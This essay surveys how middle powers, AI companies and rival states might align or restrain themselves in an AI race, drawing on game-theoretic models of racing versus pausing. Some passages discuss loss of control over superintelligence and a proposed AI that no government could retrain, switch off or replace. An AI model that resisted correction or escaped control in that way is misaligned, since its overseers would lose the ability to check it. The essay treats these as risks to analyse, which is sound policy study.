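In the trust dilemma, with the payoffs used earlier, two partners who both stay get 3 each, and one who leaves alone gets 2, so neither wants to leave if it trusts the other. Now suppose that Washington offers a reward *r* to a partner who leaves alone. Leaving alone is then worth 2 + *r*, so any reward above 1 turns the game into a prisoner's dilemma. Leicht suggests that members hand over most of their money and infrastructure at the start, in a form that nobody can take back. If a partner forfeits *d* by leaving, mutual loyalty remains stable as long as *d* is at least *r* − 1.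 A larger reward therefore requires a larger deposit, which parliaments may refuse to hand over.

The project would also need American chips. Leicht proposes that the coalition protect its supply by threatening to withhold the lithography machines and materials that Nvidia depends on. He doubts that governments will attempt any of this. In *The Future's Not Set*, guywj praises Leicht's essay but worries that it could become a case for doing nothing.

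Leicht rejects a smaller version because, if the United States keeps selling its best models, buying them is cheaper than building something slightly worse. If the United States withholds them, a developer that relies on imitating the frontier will have nothing to imitate. This argument is persuasive for general-purpose models. Brookings instead recommends building AI for hospitals, power grids, ports and other critical systems, where buyers care who controls the supplier. EU public authorities spend roughly €2 trillion a year on goods and services, and they could give new companies a market by committing part of that in advance. Airbus succeeded with binding orders and one company responsible for delivery. Gaia-X, a European cloud initiative, had neither and never produced a competitor to the American firms.

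So far, European cooperation is on a much smaller scale. In December 2026, eight companies, including ASML, Mistral and Siemens, pledged to cooperate on computing capacity, chip design and industrial models. Another 80 companies presented about 30 projects worth just over €3 billion in total, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *8 firms back projects to help EU compete in AI race*. That is less than 1% of Leicht's estimate.

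### Plans for countries that cannot catch up

Middle powers could also try to stop the race, which Amadori and colleagues proposed as an alternative to the Vassal's Wager in *How middle powers may prevent the development of artificial superintelligence*. Members of their coalition would accept verification that nobody is building superintelligence, and would press everyone else to join. They would stop exporting AI hardware and software to outsiders and restrict imports of outsiders' AI services. If an outsider's research crossed agreed red lines, they would impose targeted sanctions, then broad embargoes, and finally full economic isolation. All members would act at once, so that the target could not concentrate its retaliation on one of them. In extreme cases, they would treat dangerous research as equivalent to an armed attack and claim a right to self-defence.

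The agreement would take effect once its signatories had at least 20% of the world's GDP and 20% of its population. This protects early signatories from the economic cost of sanctions that are too weak to work. The population condition is demanding because the EU, Britain, Japan, South Korea, Canada and Australia together have less than a tenth of the world's people, so they would need India or several large developing countries to join them. As membership grew, countries that stayed outside would lose more. Eventually each superpower might join to isolate its rival, and cooperation would replace the race.

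Amadori and colleagues stress that this has to happen early, because a government that believes it is close to total victory may tolerate even complete isolation. Leicht, in *How AI Safety Is Getting Middle Powers Wrong*, says the plan is honest about what stopping the superpowers would take, but considers it politically impossible because it offers no way to back out, rewards members who defect, and asks governments to use scarce leverage on a global goal instead of their national interests.

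Middle powers have at least begun to take joint positions on AI. In September 2026, 22 leaders, including those of Canada, Germany and Australia, called for mandatory testing of frontier models and asked UN members to explore a new international institution, according to Hindustan Times' *World leaders call for global oversight of frontier AI models*. The statement is not binding, though, and the leaders of Britain and France did not sign it.

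Forethought's *How can the middle powers avoid getting trounced* assumes that American companies will probably build superintelligence, and proposes a plan in two stages. In the first, middle powers continue to supply the chips and diplomatic support that the United States needs to beat China. In return, they demand frontier AI on the same commercial terms as American companies, and comparable access for their armed forces. They make themselves harder to cut off by hosting data centres, investing in AI companies and becoming large customers. They also maintain their factories and any nuclear weapons they have that could survive a first strike.

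Allies need a credible threat to secure this bargain, and Forethought thinks their only one is to supply China instead. It admits that this is far outside what politicians would currently consider. The threat would also stop working once the United States no longer needed foreign chips, so Forethought suggests that allies eventually demand "kill switches", which would let them destroy American data centres if the United States withdrew their access.

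The second stage is a backup in case the United States becomes dominant anyway. Middle powers would insist that superintelligence be designed to refuse any order to attack or subjugate them. The United States could still grow far richer than everyone else, so it would give up little if it didn't want to conquer its allies. But for the guarantee to hold, no American government could ever retrain the AI, switch it off or replace it, which would in effect give a machine permanent military and political power. Other countries would also struggle to check the guarantee, because they would need to know whether people and other AIs could overpower the protected system. Forethought likens this to predicting who would win a civil war. It wants middle powers to start early, while they still have leverage, by demanding to see the rules that govern the US government's AI and by arguing that military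 AI should obey international law.

A joint frontier project, a ban on superintelligence and Forethought's bargain all depend on middle powers' ability to withhold chips and chipmaking machines. Middle powers cannot use this ability both to obtain American models and to stop American companies from building them. They would have to agree on which of these they want before they could form any coalition.

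Some Europeans reject such bargains. Caffarra (2026), in *“Middle Power Leverage” is Vassalage with Better Branding*, criticises proposals for Europe to attract American data centres with permits, energy subsidies and tax breaks, and to combine its industry with American models. She expects them to lead to further capture by American companies. A data centre makes each side depend on the other, but the host still needs the model owner's permission to use the models that run in it.

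### Can followers still catch up?

If leads compound as *Modeling the geopolitics of AI development* predicts, a joint frontier project may be hopeless and even a good bargaining position may not last. Commercial forces also help leads compound. *Anton Leicht on how middle powers avoid losing everything* explains that frontier companies reinvest their revenue in compute and can keep competitors from using their best models for AI research. Anthropic already limits the use of its most advanced models for frontier language model development. Followers have often kept up by studying and distilling the leaders' models, which becomes much harder when leaders withhold them.

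There is little sign yet that the best open-source developers are falling further behind. AI Frontiers estimated in July 2025 that they were roughly half a year behind, and Leicht put the gap at about four months in June 2026. Both estimates are rough, and Leicht expects the gap to grow.

A lead in AI may also matter less because making physical products is slow. If an American model discovers a new material three months before a European one does, but any factory needs 24 months to turn the material into a product, the head start makes little difference. Leicht accepts this for the near term. But the advantage would increase if the leader could patent its discoveries first, or if automated factories let it build, test and improve products much faster.

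The European Council on Foreign Relations' *Capability club* suggests that middle powers bet on new AI methods, for example in robotics, in case today's approach runs into limits. Leicht replies that an American developer with far more compute would probably find a better method first. That seems likely for methods that take many large experiments to discover, but less obvious in robotics, where Japanese and European manufacturers hold factory data that American developers cannot easily replicate.

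Leicht and Ball (2026), in *The Race Worth Winning*, argue that middle powers should compete at using frontier AI in their governments and economies, where they might even lead. To do this, they need reliable access to the models. In the podcast, Leicht recommends securing it through contracts with AI companies rather than treaties with Washington. A company with expensive data centres abroad would have a strong reason to lobby against a cut-off. But after the order of June 2026, foreign customers know that a contract with Anthropic gives them access only as long as the US government allows it.

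## The view that AI developers will act as powers in their own right

In both the two-bloc view and the hedging view, governments choose sides and treat companies mostly as assets to claim or protect, or as suppliers. Other writers expect the leading developers to pick their own partners, turn customers away and bargain with governments much as states do. Companies have held such power before. By the 19th century, the British East India Company had a private army and collected taxes. AI developers have neither, so their power would have to come from the technology they control.

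### Knowledge and access

Segal points out that frontier companies have most of the ability to build advanced models and most of the knowledge about their strengths and weaknesses. Regulators understand the technology less well, so a breakthrough or a serious flaw could take a government by surprise. In an OpenAI paper, *AI and International Security*, Pruet, Makanju and colleagues (2026) argue that security planners need better information from AI laboratories, much as Cold War planners needed help from nuclear scientists. OpenAI has an obvious interest in being needed, but the comparison probably understates the problem, because private companies are leading AI development from the start. In the nuclear case, the US government launched the Manhattan Project itself, and private companies built power plants only after a 1954 law allowed them to, as CNAS's *Who Will Make Money on AI?* (2026)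 recounts.

AI developers also decide who may use their models. In April 2026 Anthropic announced that its Mythos model had found a dangerous number of unknown software flaws, and withheld the model from the public. CNAS notes that safeguards against misuse are at each firm's discretion, so another company might have chosen differently. Segal thinks developers could go further and cut weaker states off from models, data or computing power in a dispute over taxes or content moderation.

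Anthropic already refuses some customers for political reasons. *Updating restrictions of sales to unsupported regions* bars any company, wherever it operates, that is more than half owned by firms from China or other excluded places. Anthropic justifies the rule partly by its commitment to "democratic interests". Losing access to Claude does less damage to a Chinese firm, which can turn to Chinese models, than it would to a small country that had built its public services on Claude. But cutting off one small country would also frighten a developer's other foreign customers, which gives the developer a reason not to carry out such a threat.

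### Private spending and state budgets

Public money paid for much of the early work on nuclear physics, space flight and the internet, but private investors are paying for frontier AI. Pruet and colleagues wrote in February 2026 that private spending on advanced AI had plausibly overtaken the military research budgets of nearly every country. The United States may be an exception, since in 2016 it spent over seven times as much on defence research as all the other OECD countries combined.

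Newer figures also exceed the American budget. *Wall Street wipes $1 trillion from the stock market* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) reports that Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft, Meta and SpaceX expected to make up to $828 billion in capital investments in 2026. Financial Express' *Nasdaq faces $2 trillion wipeout* includes a Reuters analysis of money already spent, which counts Oracle instead of SpaceX. The Pentagon's totals are in the Department of War's *RDT&E Programs (R-1)* (2026).

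| Spending | Period | Billions of dollars |
|---|---|---|
| Capital investment by five companies, including SpaceX | 2026, forecast | up to 828 |
| Capital investment by five companies, including Oracle | January to September 2026 | 556.9 |
| Pentagon research, development and testing | Fiscal 2025 | 143.3 |
| Pentagon research, development and testing | Fiscal 2026 | 210.4 |
| Pentagon research, development and testing | Fiscal 2027, requested | 343.7 |

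The Congressional Research Service's *FY2027 Defense Budget* (2026) confirms that the last figure is a request. More than a third of it is mandatory funding, outside the annual spending bills. The comparison is also loose because the companies spend on buildings and chips, many of which serve ordinary customers, while the Pentagon spends on designing and testing weapons. Still, the comparison does show that no government could easily replace what the companies are building.

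Companies, however, have to keep persuading investors to fund them. In the first nine months of 2026 the five firms in the Reuters analysis invested $14 billion more than their businesses generated in cash, the first such shortfall since 2011. On 30 October companies in the Nasdaq 100 lost over $1 trillion of market value, partly because of worries about AI spending. A government can usually raise taxes or borrow to get through a slump like that, but a developer might need a rescue and would then have to accept the government's terms. CNAS also sees a danger for the government, because a supplier that is too big to fail is hard to discipline.

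### What moves a developer's choice

A developer's loyalties depend partly on who pays it. CNAS distinguishes four markets: businesses, consumers, governments, and the developer's own use of its AI, for instance to target advertising. Businesses and governments tend to buy cautiously and demand safe, secure products. Internal use is the hardest for outsiders to monitor. A company that kept its best AI for itself also would not depend on foreign customers, so it might be the most independent.

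For now, companies want foreign sales, which can set them against their own government. Nvidia, a chip supplier, is the clearest case. The AI Now Institute, an American research group critical of large technology companies, reports that Nvidia and Oracle objected to chip export limits that closed off a huge market. Nvidia also coined the term "sovereign AI" and encourages countries to build national systems, which would mostly run on its chips. It therefore profits when governments try to depend less on the big American cloud firms. Model developers have similar worries. After the US government's order against Anthropic in June 2026, the cloud analyst David Linthicum told Fortune (2026) that foreign customers might drift towards domestic models, although he thought Europe had no real alternative.

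Investors, including the Gulf sovereign wealth funds that have put billions into AI, would have difficulty pulling Anthropic towards their own countries. Under the share structure in Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the founders' company has 50.1% of the votes on most shareholder matters, and a trust with no financial stake chooses a majority of the directors. Strategic business partners mainly hold shares without votes. A fund could not order the company to change sides, though it could refuse to invest again.

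Suppliers have a stronger hold on Anthropic. It has agreed to spend at least $110 billion with Amazon by April 2036 and up to $120.5 billion with SpaceXAI into 2029, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic’s IPO filing warns of catastrophic AI risks to humanity*. The SpaceXAI payments will reach about $3.1 billion a month, more than Anthropic's average monthly revenue of $2.7 billion in the first half of 2026, though that revenue was growing fast. The Indian Express' *What Anthropic’s IPO filing reveals about its soaring revenues* cites a New York Times tally of up to $807 billion in computing agreements over the coming decade, some of them conditional. Almost any dispute that cut Anthropic off from its American suppliers would cripple it, and no other country could soon offer it as much computing power.

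Military contracts bring in much less. In July 2025 the Pentagon awarded several AI companies contracts of $200 million, about 1% of Anthropic's revenue in the first half of 2026. A developer that takes such work probably cares as much about influence in Washington, or the cause itself, as about the fee.

Employees can stop a company from taking military work. In 2018 Google employees walked out over Project Maven, a Pentagon programme to speed up the military's use of AI, and the company limited its involvement. By 2026 several large technology companies were openly doing military work (Bego, *How a surge in defence and dual-use technology investment*, Chatham House, 2026). Google dropped its ban on AI for weapons and surveillance in February 2025 despite continuing protests, according to the AI Now Institute. Employees therefore seem to have less power over this choice than in 2018, though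 researchers whom rivals would hire can still threaten to leave.

Founders' beliefs about risk matter most at companies they still control, such as Anthropic. Those beliefs can cost a company money. Anthropic disclosed in its prospectus that it delayed training a powerful model over security concerns, according to The Indian Express. But a founder who fears AI can still take sides. In a 2024 essay, Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, described an "entente" of allied countries that would develop AI quickly while restricting their rivals' access to key chips. He warns of catastrophe and also wants one side to win, and Anthropic's ban on Chinese-owned customers is consistent with both positions.

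### Did companies create the race?

Critics of the industry think American companies have already shaped the contest by telling politicians that the country was in a race. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* traces the fear of falling behind China to 2017, when China set a goal of becoming a world leader in AI by 2030. In 2018, Facebook's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, appeared before the Senate after a scandal over users' data and argued that restricting innovation in areas such as facial recognition would cause American firms to fall behind Chinese competitors.

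Defence suppliers used the same argument to ask for larger budgets. Alexandr Wang, then head of the data company Scale AI, told a House subcommittee that China was spending three times as much on AI as the United States. Scale won a $249 million Pentagon deal in 2022, and the software company Palantir, which also pushed for more military AI, won contracts worth up to $10 billion. The Pentagon's AI budget request rose from about $800 million in 2021 to $1.8 billion in 2024. In 2021 a national commission led by Eric Schmidt, a former head of Google, and including many industry insiders, called for a fivefold increase in the Pentagon's AI spending and tighter export controls on chipmaking equipment. The Biden administration introduced sweeping export controls in 2022.

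The AI Now Institute adds that the race argument helped companies oppose regulation, including a federal data protection law and a package of antitrust reforms in 2022. OpenAI has claimed that national security requires broader rights to train AI on copyrighted work. It has also threatened to move its business if the US government did not support it enough. A multinational company would bargain with a state in this way, although OpenAI would struggle to move while it relied on American data centres.

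This record shows that companies used the race argument and that many of them gained from it. It is weaker evidence that they won the contracts because of the argument, or that they invented the rivalry. Transformer accepts that some advocates are sincere. It also discloses that its main funder, Coefficient Giving, supported two of the research organisations it credits with shaping Biden's policy.

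People who think the rivalry is real can point out that Beijing published its plan before most of this lobbying began. The Chinese military now uses DeepSeek's models in experiments with autonomous drones, according to Bego. CNAS argues that dominance in AI could substantially change the military balance, and that a large share of the world market would give China economic leverage over other countries. Chan doubts that Beijing is racing towards superintelligence, but the rivalry could be real even if it isn't. Companies may therefore have exaggerated a real rivalry, and they could not control what officials did once those officials believed in it. Nvidia, for example, lost some of its best customers because of the export controls that followed from the race argument.

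### Developers without a strong state tie

Some developers have little to do with either superpower's government, and they could matter most by publishing their models' weights. A developer that does this can no longer control who uses the model, so both sides can use it, and anyone with enough skill can remove its safeguards. According to Rohozinski's *Sovereignty by Download*, Kimi K2.6, from the Beijing start-up Moonshot AI, briefly led a ranking of open-weight models in April 2026. The Chinese government can put pressure on Moonshot, but neither the government nor the company can recall copies already downloaded abroad. Many American firms build on Chinese open-weight models.

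Whether a small laboratory could shift the balance of power depends on how much computing the important capabilities need. Pruet and colleagues describe two extremes. If the next capability thresholds require far more resources than anyone has yet invested, only the United States and perhaps China will reach them. If they require very little, small groups might develop military capabilities that disrupt the peace.

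A published discovery could help the follower in the cases in between. Suppose a militarily important capability takes 100 units of computing power to develop, and the leader has 150 units and the follower 60. If a university group publishes a method that halves the requirement, the follower can develop the capability too. That matters a great deal if the follower only needs to have the capability, as with a cyberweapon that can disable a power grid. But the leader still has two and a half times as much computing power, so the discovery changes little if the contest depends on who has the better AI at every moment.

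A small laboratory could also sell such a method to one side, or sell itself to a larger company, as DeepMind did to Google. Falling share prices might help the laboratories that stay independent. Bego suggests that if investors lose faith in expensive frontier models, demand could shift towards cheaper open-source ones that more companies and countries can produce.

A company based outside both superpowers is not necessarily neutral, though. Helsing, a German firm that develops military AI, wants Europe to control its own systems and decide how much autonomy weapons should have. Its founder wants Europe to be a third side and does not plan to supply the two superpowers equally.

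### Are firms and states merging?

Helsing is one of Bego's examples of "patriotic tech", her term for commercial AI companies that become part of their country's defence system. If this trend continues, it weakens the case that developers will act as separate powers. In December 2025 the Pentagon launched a platform that offers its three million staff models from Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI. Executives from several large technology companies have joined the US Army. Palantir argued in its 2026 manifesto that Silicon Valley's engineers have an obligation to help defend the nation. People from the industry also hold civilian posts in government, including Michael Kratsios, who came from Scale AI and directs science and technology policy at the White House.

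China has a more formal arrangement. Under its doctrine of civil-military fusion, the state expects private companies to help modernise the armed forces, and supports the most promising ones by being an early customer. Segal accepts that Chinese firms and the Communist Party sometimes want different things, but has little doubt that the party is in command. South Korea and Israel also tie their technology companies closely to defence.

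In the United States it is less clear who would control such a merger. The government can punish a company that refuses its demands, as Anthropic found in its dispute with the Pentagon. But armed forces that depend on a few companies' models cannot easily give them up, and former industry executives help write the rules. Bego worries that this mutual dependence could push both sides to drop safeguards and deploy AI too early. The government and the companies might then act together abroad while still disagreeing at home about who makes the decisions.

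Foreign customers may not care whether the company or its government is in charge if the result is the same for them. In 2025 the chief prosecutor of the International Criminal Court reportedly lost access to email and other cloud services after the Trump administration imposed sanctions on the court. Cases like this give governments a reason to treat an American supplier as an extension of the US government, whatever the company intends. Bego expects them to turn to domestic or allied suppliers, which could eventually produce several competing AI blocs. Hedging would also be harder, because a country that buys from both OpenAI and Anthropic is protected against the failure of either company but still depends on the US government.

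## The view that rivals will restrain themselves together

Most of the alignments described so far assume the race will continue. A fourth group of writers thinks the United States and China could stop it out of self-interest, because racing may not be worth the risk even for the likely winner.

The usual objection fits in one line. Catalini, Hui and Wu (2026), in *Some Simple Economics of AGI*, suppose that a state's security depends on how its AI compares with its rival's:

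A's security = A's capability − ψ × B's capability

The rivalry weight ψ measures how much B's progress hurts A. Safety work slows progress, so if A alone takes more care, its capability falls while B's does not, and A becomes less secure. B faces the same choice, so both cut safety to the lowest level they can get away with. Catalini and colleagues call this a prisoner's dilemma. They think it fits geopolitical contests because defeat by a rival is a more immediate danger than AI drifting out of control.

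Suppose each state would reach a capability of 10 by racing and 8 by being careful. If ψ is 1.5, each gets −5 when both race and −4 when both are careful, but a state that is careful alone gets −7. This is a prisoner's dilemma. If ψ is 0.5, each gets 5 when both race and only 4 when both are careful, so neither would want an agreement, a situation game theorists call deadlock. In both cases the states race because the formula has no term for disaster. It describes governments that care only about relative capability, and advocates of restraint doubt that governments would care only about that if they understood the risks.

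Adding the risk of disaster can change the type of game rivals are playing. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) uses a repeated race that starts as a deadlock, with unsafe development bringing a higher payoff in every round. Two players who always choose safety expect a total payoff of 59. Two who never choose it expect 68 multiplied by their chance of avoiding disaster. Once the accumulated risk passes about 13%, both do better if both choose safety, even though the unsafe choice is still tempting in each round.

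### Why a race worth winning is dangerous

Katzke and Futerman (2024), in *The Manhattan Trap*, start from two premises that they attribute to people who want the United States to race. One is that superintelligence would give its first developer a decisive military advantage. The other is that states are rational, understand this, and care most about their own survival. Katzke and Futerman argue that if both are true, the race is extremely dangerous for everyone in it.

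The first danger is war, because a rival that understood the stakes would see an American project as a threat to its existence and might attack the data centres before the project finished. The United States would be safe from attack if China had not noticed what superintelligence could do, but then there would be no race. Secrecy would not protect the project either, because it needs too much electricity and equipment to hide. China might hold back because it expected to win, but then the race would be too close for either side to spend time on safety. Better protection against spies would help little, because it would stop China from keeping up by stealing research but give it more reason to attack.

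The second danger is loss of control. If AI improved gradually, other states would have time to catch up or intervene, so a decisive advantage probably requires a very sudden jump in capability. Engineers would then have little time to adapt their methods of control. An AI able to defeat every foreign army could also defeat the army of the state that built it. Katzke and Futerman argue that loss of control is more likely, and would be worse, if superintelligence is as powerful as advocates of racing believe, but they don't estimate how likely it is.

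Even a project that avoided both might destroy the political system it was meant to defend. The few people in charge of a superintelligence would have the same advantage over their own country as over its enemies, which would make a coup much easier. They would also have built it quickly and secretly, with little democratic oversight.

If these dangers are serious, each state would rather not build superintelligence as long as the other doesn't, which makes the game a trust dilemma. Katzke and Futerman give an example with numerical payoffs. Arranged in the order their definition requires, the payoffs are 10 for each state if both hold back, 2 for a state that races alone, 1 for each if both race, and 0 for a state that holds back alone. With these numbers, a state should hold back if it thinks there is more than a one in nine chance that its rival will too.

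In one of their own, less encouraging examples, the United States is about to build superintelligence and sees a 10% chance of losing control of it. It also sees a 20% chance that China will build it if the United States stops. It considers a Chinese victory as bad as losing control, so it goes ahead. An agreement would have to persuade the United States that the chance of China building superintelligence was below 10%.

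The argument also has little force against anyone who rejects the first premise. In *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025), written with Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, the political scientist James Fearon doubts that AI could disarm a well-prepared nuclear power. Nobody could rehearse such a strike in realistic conditions, and the defender could use decoys or other delivery systems. If he is right, a race would be less dangerous, but the prize would also be smaller. Governments might still compete for markets and ordinary military advantages, and Katzke and Futerman accept that the United States can seek a general technological lead without racing to superintelligence.

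### From one race to four worlds

Later modellers have built on the model in *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013; published in a journal in 2016). Each team has a random capability between 0 and *μ* and chooses a safety level between 0 and 1. The team with the highest capability minus safety builds the first AI. The winner's safety level is the probability that its AI works, so a level of 0.6 means a 40% chance of disaster. A team receives a payoff of 1 if it succeeds, 1 − *e* if a rival succeeds, and 0 if there is a disaster, where *e* is the enmity between teams.

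If nobody knows how capable any team is, each of *n* teams chooses a safety level of *μ*/(*en*), up to a maximum of 1. With *μ* = 1 and full enmity (*e* = 1), two teams run a 50% risk of disaster and five teams run an 80% risk. Halving the enmity between two teams removes the risk. If two teams at full enmity learn each other's capabilities, the risk rises from 50% to 67%, because a leader that sees a rival close behind takes fewer precautions.

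In this model, disaster can't be worse than a hated rival's victory. Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, drop that limit. They consider two states, a leader and a follower, and four variables:

| Variable | Meaning | Range |
|---|---|---|
| Capability gap (Δ) | The leader's advantage in computing power, research and wealth | 0 upwards |
| Winner's advantage (*W*) | How much the loser gives up if the winner's AI is safe | 0 (nothing) to 1 (everything) |
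| Cost of uncontrolled AI (*C*) | How bad a disaster is for both states, when a safe win is worth 1 | 0 upwards |
| Technological uncertainty (σ) | How far the more capable state can be from certain victory | Above 0 |

Roussel and colleagues describe the last variable, σ, as uncertainty about whether superintelligence is possible. But in their equations one of the two states always wins, so σ works more like luck.

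Each state either pauses, which removes all risk from its own project, or races with a 15% risk of catastrophe. They base the 15% on surveys of AI researchers. In one, with over 2,700 respondents, between 38% and 51% saw at least a 10% chance of outcomes as bad as human extinction. The team admits that such estimates are very uncertain. If *s* is a state's own safety level and *r* its rival's (1 for pausing, 0.85 for racing), the state's expected payoff is:

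chance of winning × [*s* − (1 − *s*)*C*] + chance of losing × [*r*(1 − *W*) − (1 − *r*)*C*]

The four variables determine which of four "worlds" the states end up in. In Safe Harmony, disaster would be so damaging that both pause without needing to trust each other. In Trust, each pauses only if it expects the other to. In Preemption, both race because they fear defeat more than disaster. In Subversion, the leader pauses, but the follower sees a chance to overtake it and races.

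### When pausing pays

Suppose the two states are equally capable (Δ = 0), the winner takes everything (*W* = 1) and luck matters little (σ = 0.1). If both pause, each has a 50% chance of a safe win, for an expected payoff of 0.5. If A races while B pauses, A's chance of winning rises to 1/(1 + *e*^(−0.15/0.1)), or 82% (*e* is the mathematical constant, about 2.718). If A wins, its AI works 85% of the time and causes a disaster 15% of the time. A's expected payoff from racing is therefore 0.82 × (0.85 − 0.15*C*), which is lower than the 0.5 from pausing once *C* exceeds about 1.59.

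Losing to a safe rival is worth 0 here, so *C* measures how much worse a disaster would be than defeat. If the rival pauses, pausing too is better than racing when the gap between defeat and disaster is at least 1.59 times the gap between victory and defeat. A president who thinks human extinction is far worse than Chinese dominance would easily meet this condition. One who thinks the two are equally bad would have a *C* of 0 and would race.

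Pausing while the rival races pays only if *C* is above 8.86. A would then win just 18% of the time and would still face most of the risk. Between the two cutoffs, the states are in a trust dilemma. With *C* at 4, for example, the payoffs are:

| | B pauses | B races |
|---|---|---|
| A pauses | 0.50, 0.50 | −0.31, 0.20 |
| A races | 0.20, −0.31 | −0.18, −0.18 |

A should pause here if it sees at least a 31% chance that B will. If *C* were only 2, A would need to be 79% sure. Convincing rivals that a disaster would be worse can therefore partly substitute for building trust between them.

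A capability gap complicates this. On the same scale, racing against a paused rival is worth an extra 0.15 of capability. Keeping the other variables as they were, the formulas give these cutoffs:

| Gap (Δ) | *C* above which both can stably pause | *C* above which pausing is the only stable outcome |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.59 | 8.86 |
| 0.05 | 2.22 | 6.45 |
| 0.20 | 3.56 | 3.56 |

A larger gap makes a joint pause harder to reach, because the follower has more to gain from cutting corners. But it makes the leader more willing to pause without a promise from the follower. With a gap of 0.20 and *C* between 1.35 and 3.56, the leader pauses and the follower races, which is the Subversion world. The leader still wins 62% of the time. The United States has far more AI chips than China, so it might be able to take the risk of pausing alone, but Roussel and colleagues give no way to convert a lead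 in chips into a value of Δ.

Other changes make a joint pause easier. At parity, cutting *W* to 0.7 lowers the first cutoff from 1.59 to 0.81, and doubling σ lowers it to 0.76. A promise to share the benefits of superintelligence could therefore help prevent a race, if the rival believed it. Safer racing would make a pause harder. Cutting the risk from 15% to 5% would raise the cutoff to 2.93, even though racing would then also gain less speed. So progress in AI safety might make governments less willing to pause.

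The model's assumptions also favor pausing. In the model, a pause makes superintelligence perfectly safe, and one of the two states then builds it. If a pause left some risk, or delayed the benefits for decades, it would be worth less than 0.5 to each state.

### How far off, and how likely

The RAND report *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* (Abraham, Kavner and Moon, 2025) finds a similar dividing line with fewer variables. In its model, two countries choose between normal and accelerated development, and if either accelerates, both bear a shared cost. A country that accelerates alone gains the increase in its chance of coming first, multiplied by the difference between the first and second prizes. If first place is worth 10 and second place 2, and acceleration raises the chance of winning from 50% to 75%, the gain is 2. The game is then a prisoner's dilemma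 if the shared cost is below 2 and a trust dilemma if it is above 2.

Abraham and colleagues then let the countries choose repeatedly until one of them builds AGI, with both earning ordinary returns from their AI in the meantime. Suppose the gain from accelerating alone is still 2 and the shared cost is 1, but normal development earns 0.5 more than accelerating each round until AGI arrives. If AGI has a 10% chance of arriving in each round, accelerating brings an expected net gain of 0.1 but loses 0.45 in ordinary returns, so restraint is the better choice. At a 50% chance, the gain is 0.5 and the loss only 0.25, so accelerating is better. Rivals would therefore find it easier to agree on restraint while AGI still seems distant, which is also when they feel least pressure to do so. But if accelerating earns more in the meantime, as the companies now spending hundreds of billions of dollars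 presumably expect, ordinary returns become another reason to race.

Root, another RAND author, is more pessimistic about repeated games. Root's *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (2026) starts with a game in which the United States and China sabotage each other, although cooperation would bring the most economic growth. Repeating the game, adding "wonder weapons" and allowing first strikes all worsen the outcome. Root finds possible conditions for cooperation only after adding risks that accumulate, such as misuse and loss of control. Fudenberg and Koh also study how rivals might cooperate, in *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026).

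The online essay *The AI Race is Not a Prisoner’s Dilemma* calculates how likely doom must be for restraint to be stable. If neither side builds superintelligence, the status quo continues, which the essay scores as 0 for both. A side that builds it alone either wins or causes doom. If doom is as bad as winning is good, restraint is stable, and the race is a trust dilemma, only when the risk of doom is above 50%. If doom is nine times as bad, the risk only has to be above 10%. The severity of losing to the rival doesn't affect this cutoff, because a rival that is holding back can't win.

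However, the worse losing is, the more each side needs to trust the other. Suppose winning is worth 1, doom is worth −9 and the risk of doom is 15%. If losing is worth −1, a state should hold back only if it is at least 63% sure that its rival will. If losing is worth −5, it needs to be 84% sure. Aschenbrenner's objection still has force. He expects any agreement to be very unstable because one side could "break out" late in the process and gain a permanent lead, so he would presumably put the value of losing very low.

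### Enemies who became allies

Rivals have joined forces before against a threat they feared more than each other. *The Coalition* (2025), published by MIRI, the institute Barnett and Scher wrote for, lists several cases. Athens and Sparta fought Persia together. Britain and France were allies in the Crimean War 39 years after the Napoleonic Wars, and Russia and Japan were on the same side in the First World War nine years after fighting each other. China's Nationalists and Communists suspended their civil war to resist Japan. The United States and Iran both fought Islamic State in Iraq, partly through separate campaigns, so rivals can sometimes pursue a common aim without becoming partners.

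These cases show that hatred and ideology don't rule out cooperation. But the list contains only successes, so it can't show how often a common threat fails to unite rivals. The enemies were also easy to recognise, and several had already attacked. Britain and the Soviet Union became allies only after Germany invaded the Soviet Union in 1941. If states waited for a superintelligence to attack before they cooperated, they would probably be too late.

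Rivals may also hope to benefit from the threat AI poses. The Greek cities that allied against Persia could not hope to build and control an empire like it, but the leading AI powers may hope to build and control superintelligence. MIRI accepts that AI is not an external threat in the way a hostile state is, and expects the threat to become clearer with time. It also thinks a halt might have to last for decades, whereas the wartime alliance with the Soviet Union lasted about four years.

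Advocates of restraint disagree about how much enforcement it would need. Katzke and Futerman think a state that trusts its rival has no reason to cheat, so an agreement would need little. MIRI expects some governments and companies to want superintelligence whatever the risk. It compares the effort to a war and wants the coalition to make building superintelligence impossible for everyone, including its own members. MIRI's approach is safer if even one capable actor is reckless, but governments would have to commit to much more.

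### Beliefs, numbers and inspections

Governments act on the risk they perceive, which may differ from the real one. Roussel and colleagues argue that the perceived harm from losing control is rising. They point to the 28 countries that signed the Bletchley Declaration on AI risks in 2023, the safety institutes that several governments then founded, and a 2023 poll in which 61% of Americans thought AI posed risks to humanity. Most of this evidence is from 2023 and 2024, and it shows concern more clearly than willingness to give up a lead. In 2025 the chief executive of Alibaba announced a plan to develop superintelligence, with over $53 billion of investment.

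Both sides also have to hold the belief, because one player set on racing is enough to prevent cooperation. In the worked case at parity, a joint pause would fail if A put *C* at 4 and B put it at 1. Karl Mueller, another contributor to the collection by Kreps and colleagues, warns that false beliefs can also start a conflict. The leader of a nuclear power might attack first out of fear that AI was about to disarm the country, even if AI could never do so.

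Most of these models have only two players. Roussel and colleagues justify this by pointing out that computing power and talent are highly concentrated, but they expect additional players to make a pause harder. A state has to trust every rival that could build superintelligence. If each of five rivals has an independent 90% chance of holding back, the chance that all five do is only 59%. Treating a country as one player also leaves out the people who make its decisions. An American president faces an election every four years, and the downsides of a pause might arrive well before its benefits.

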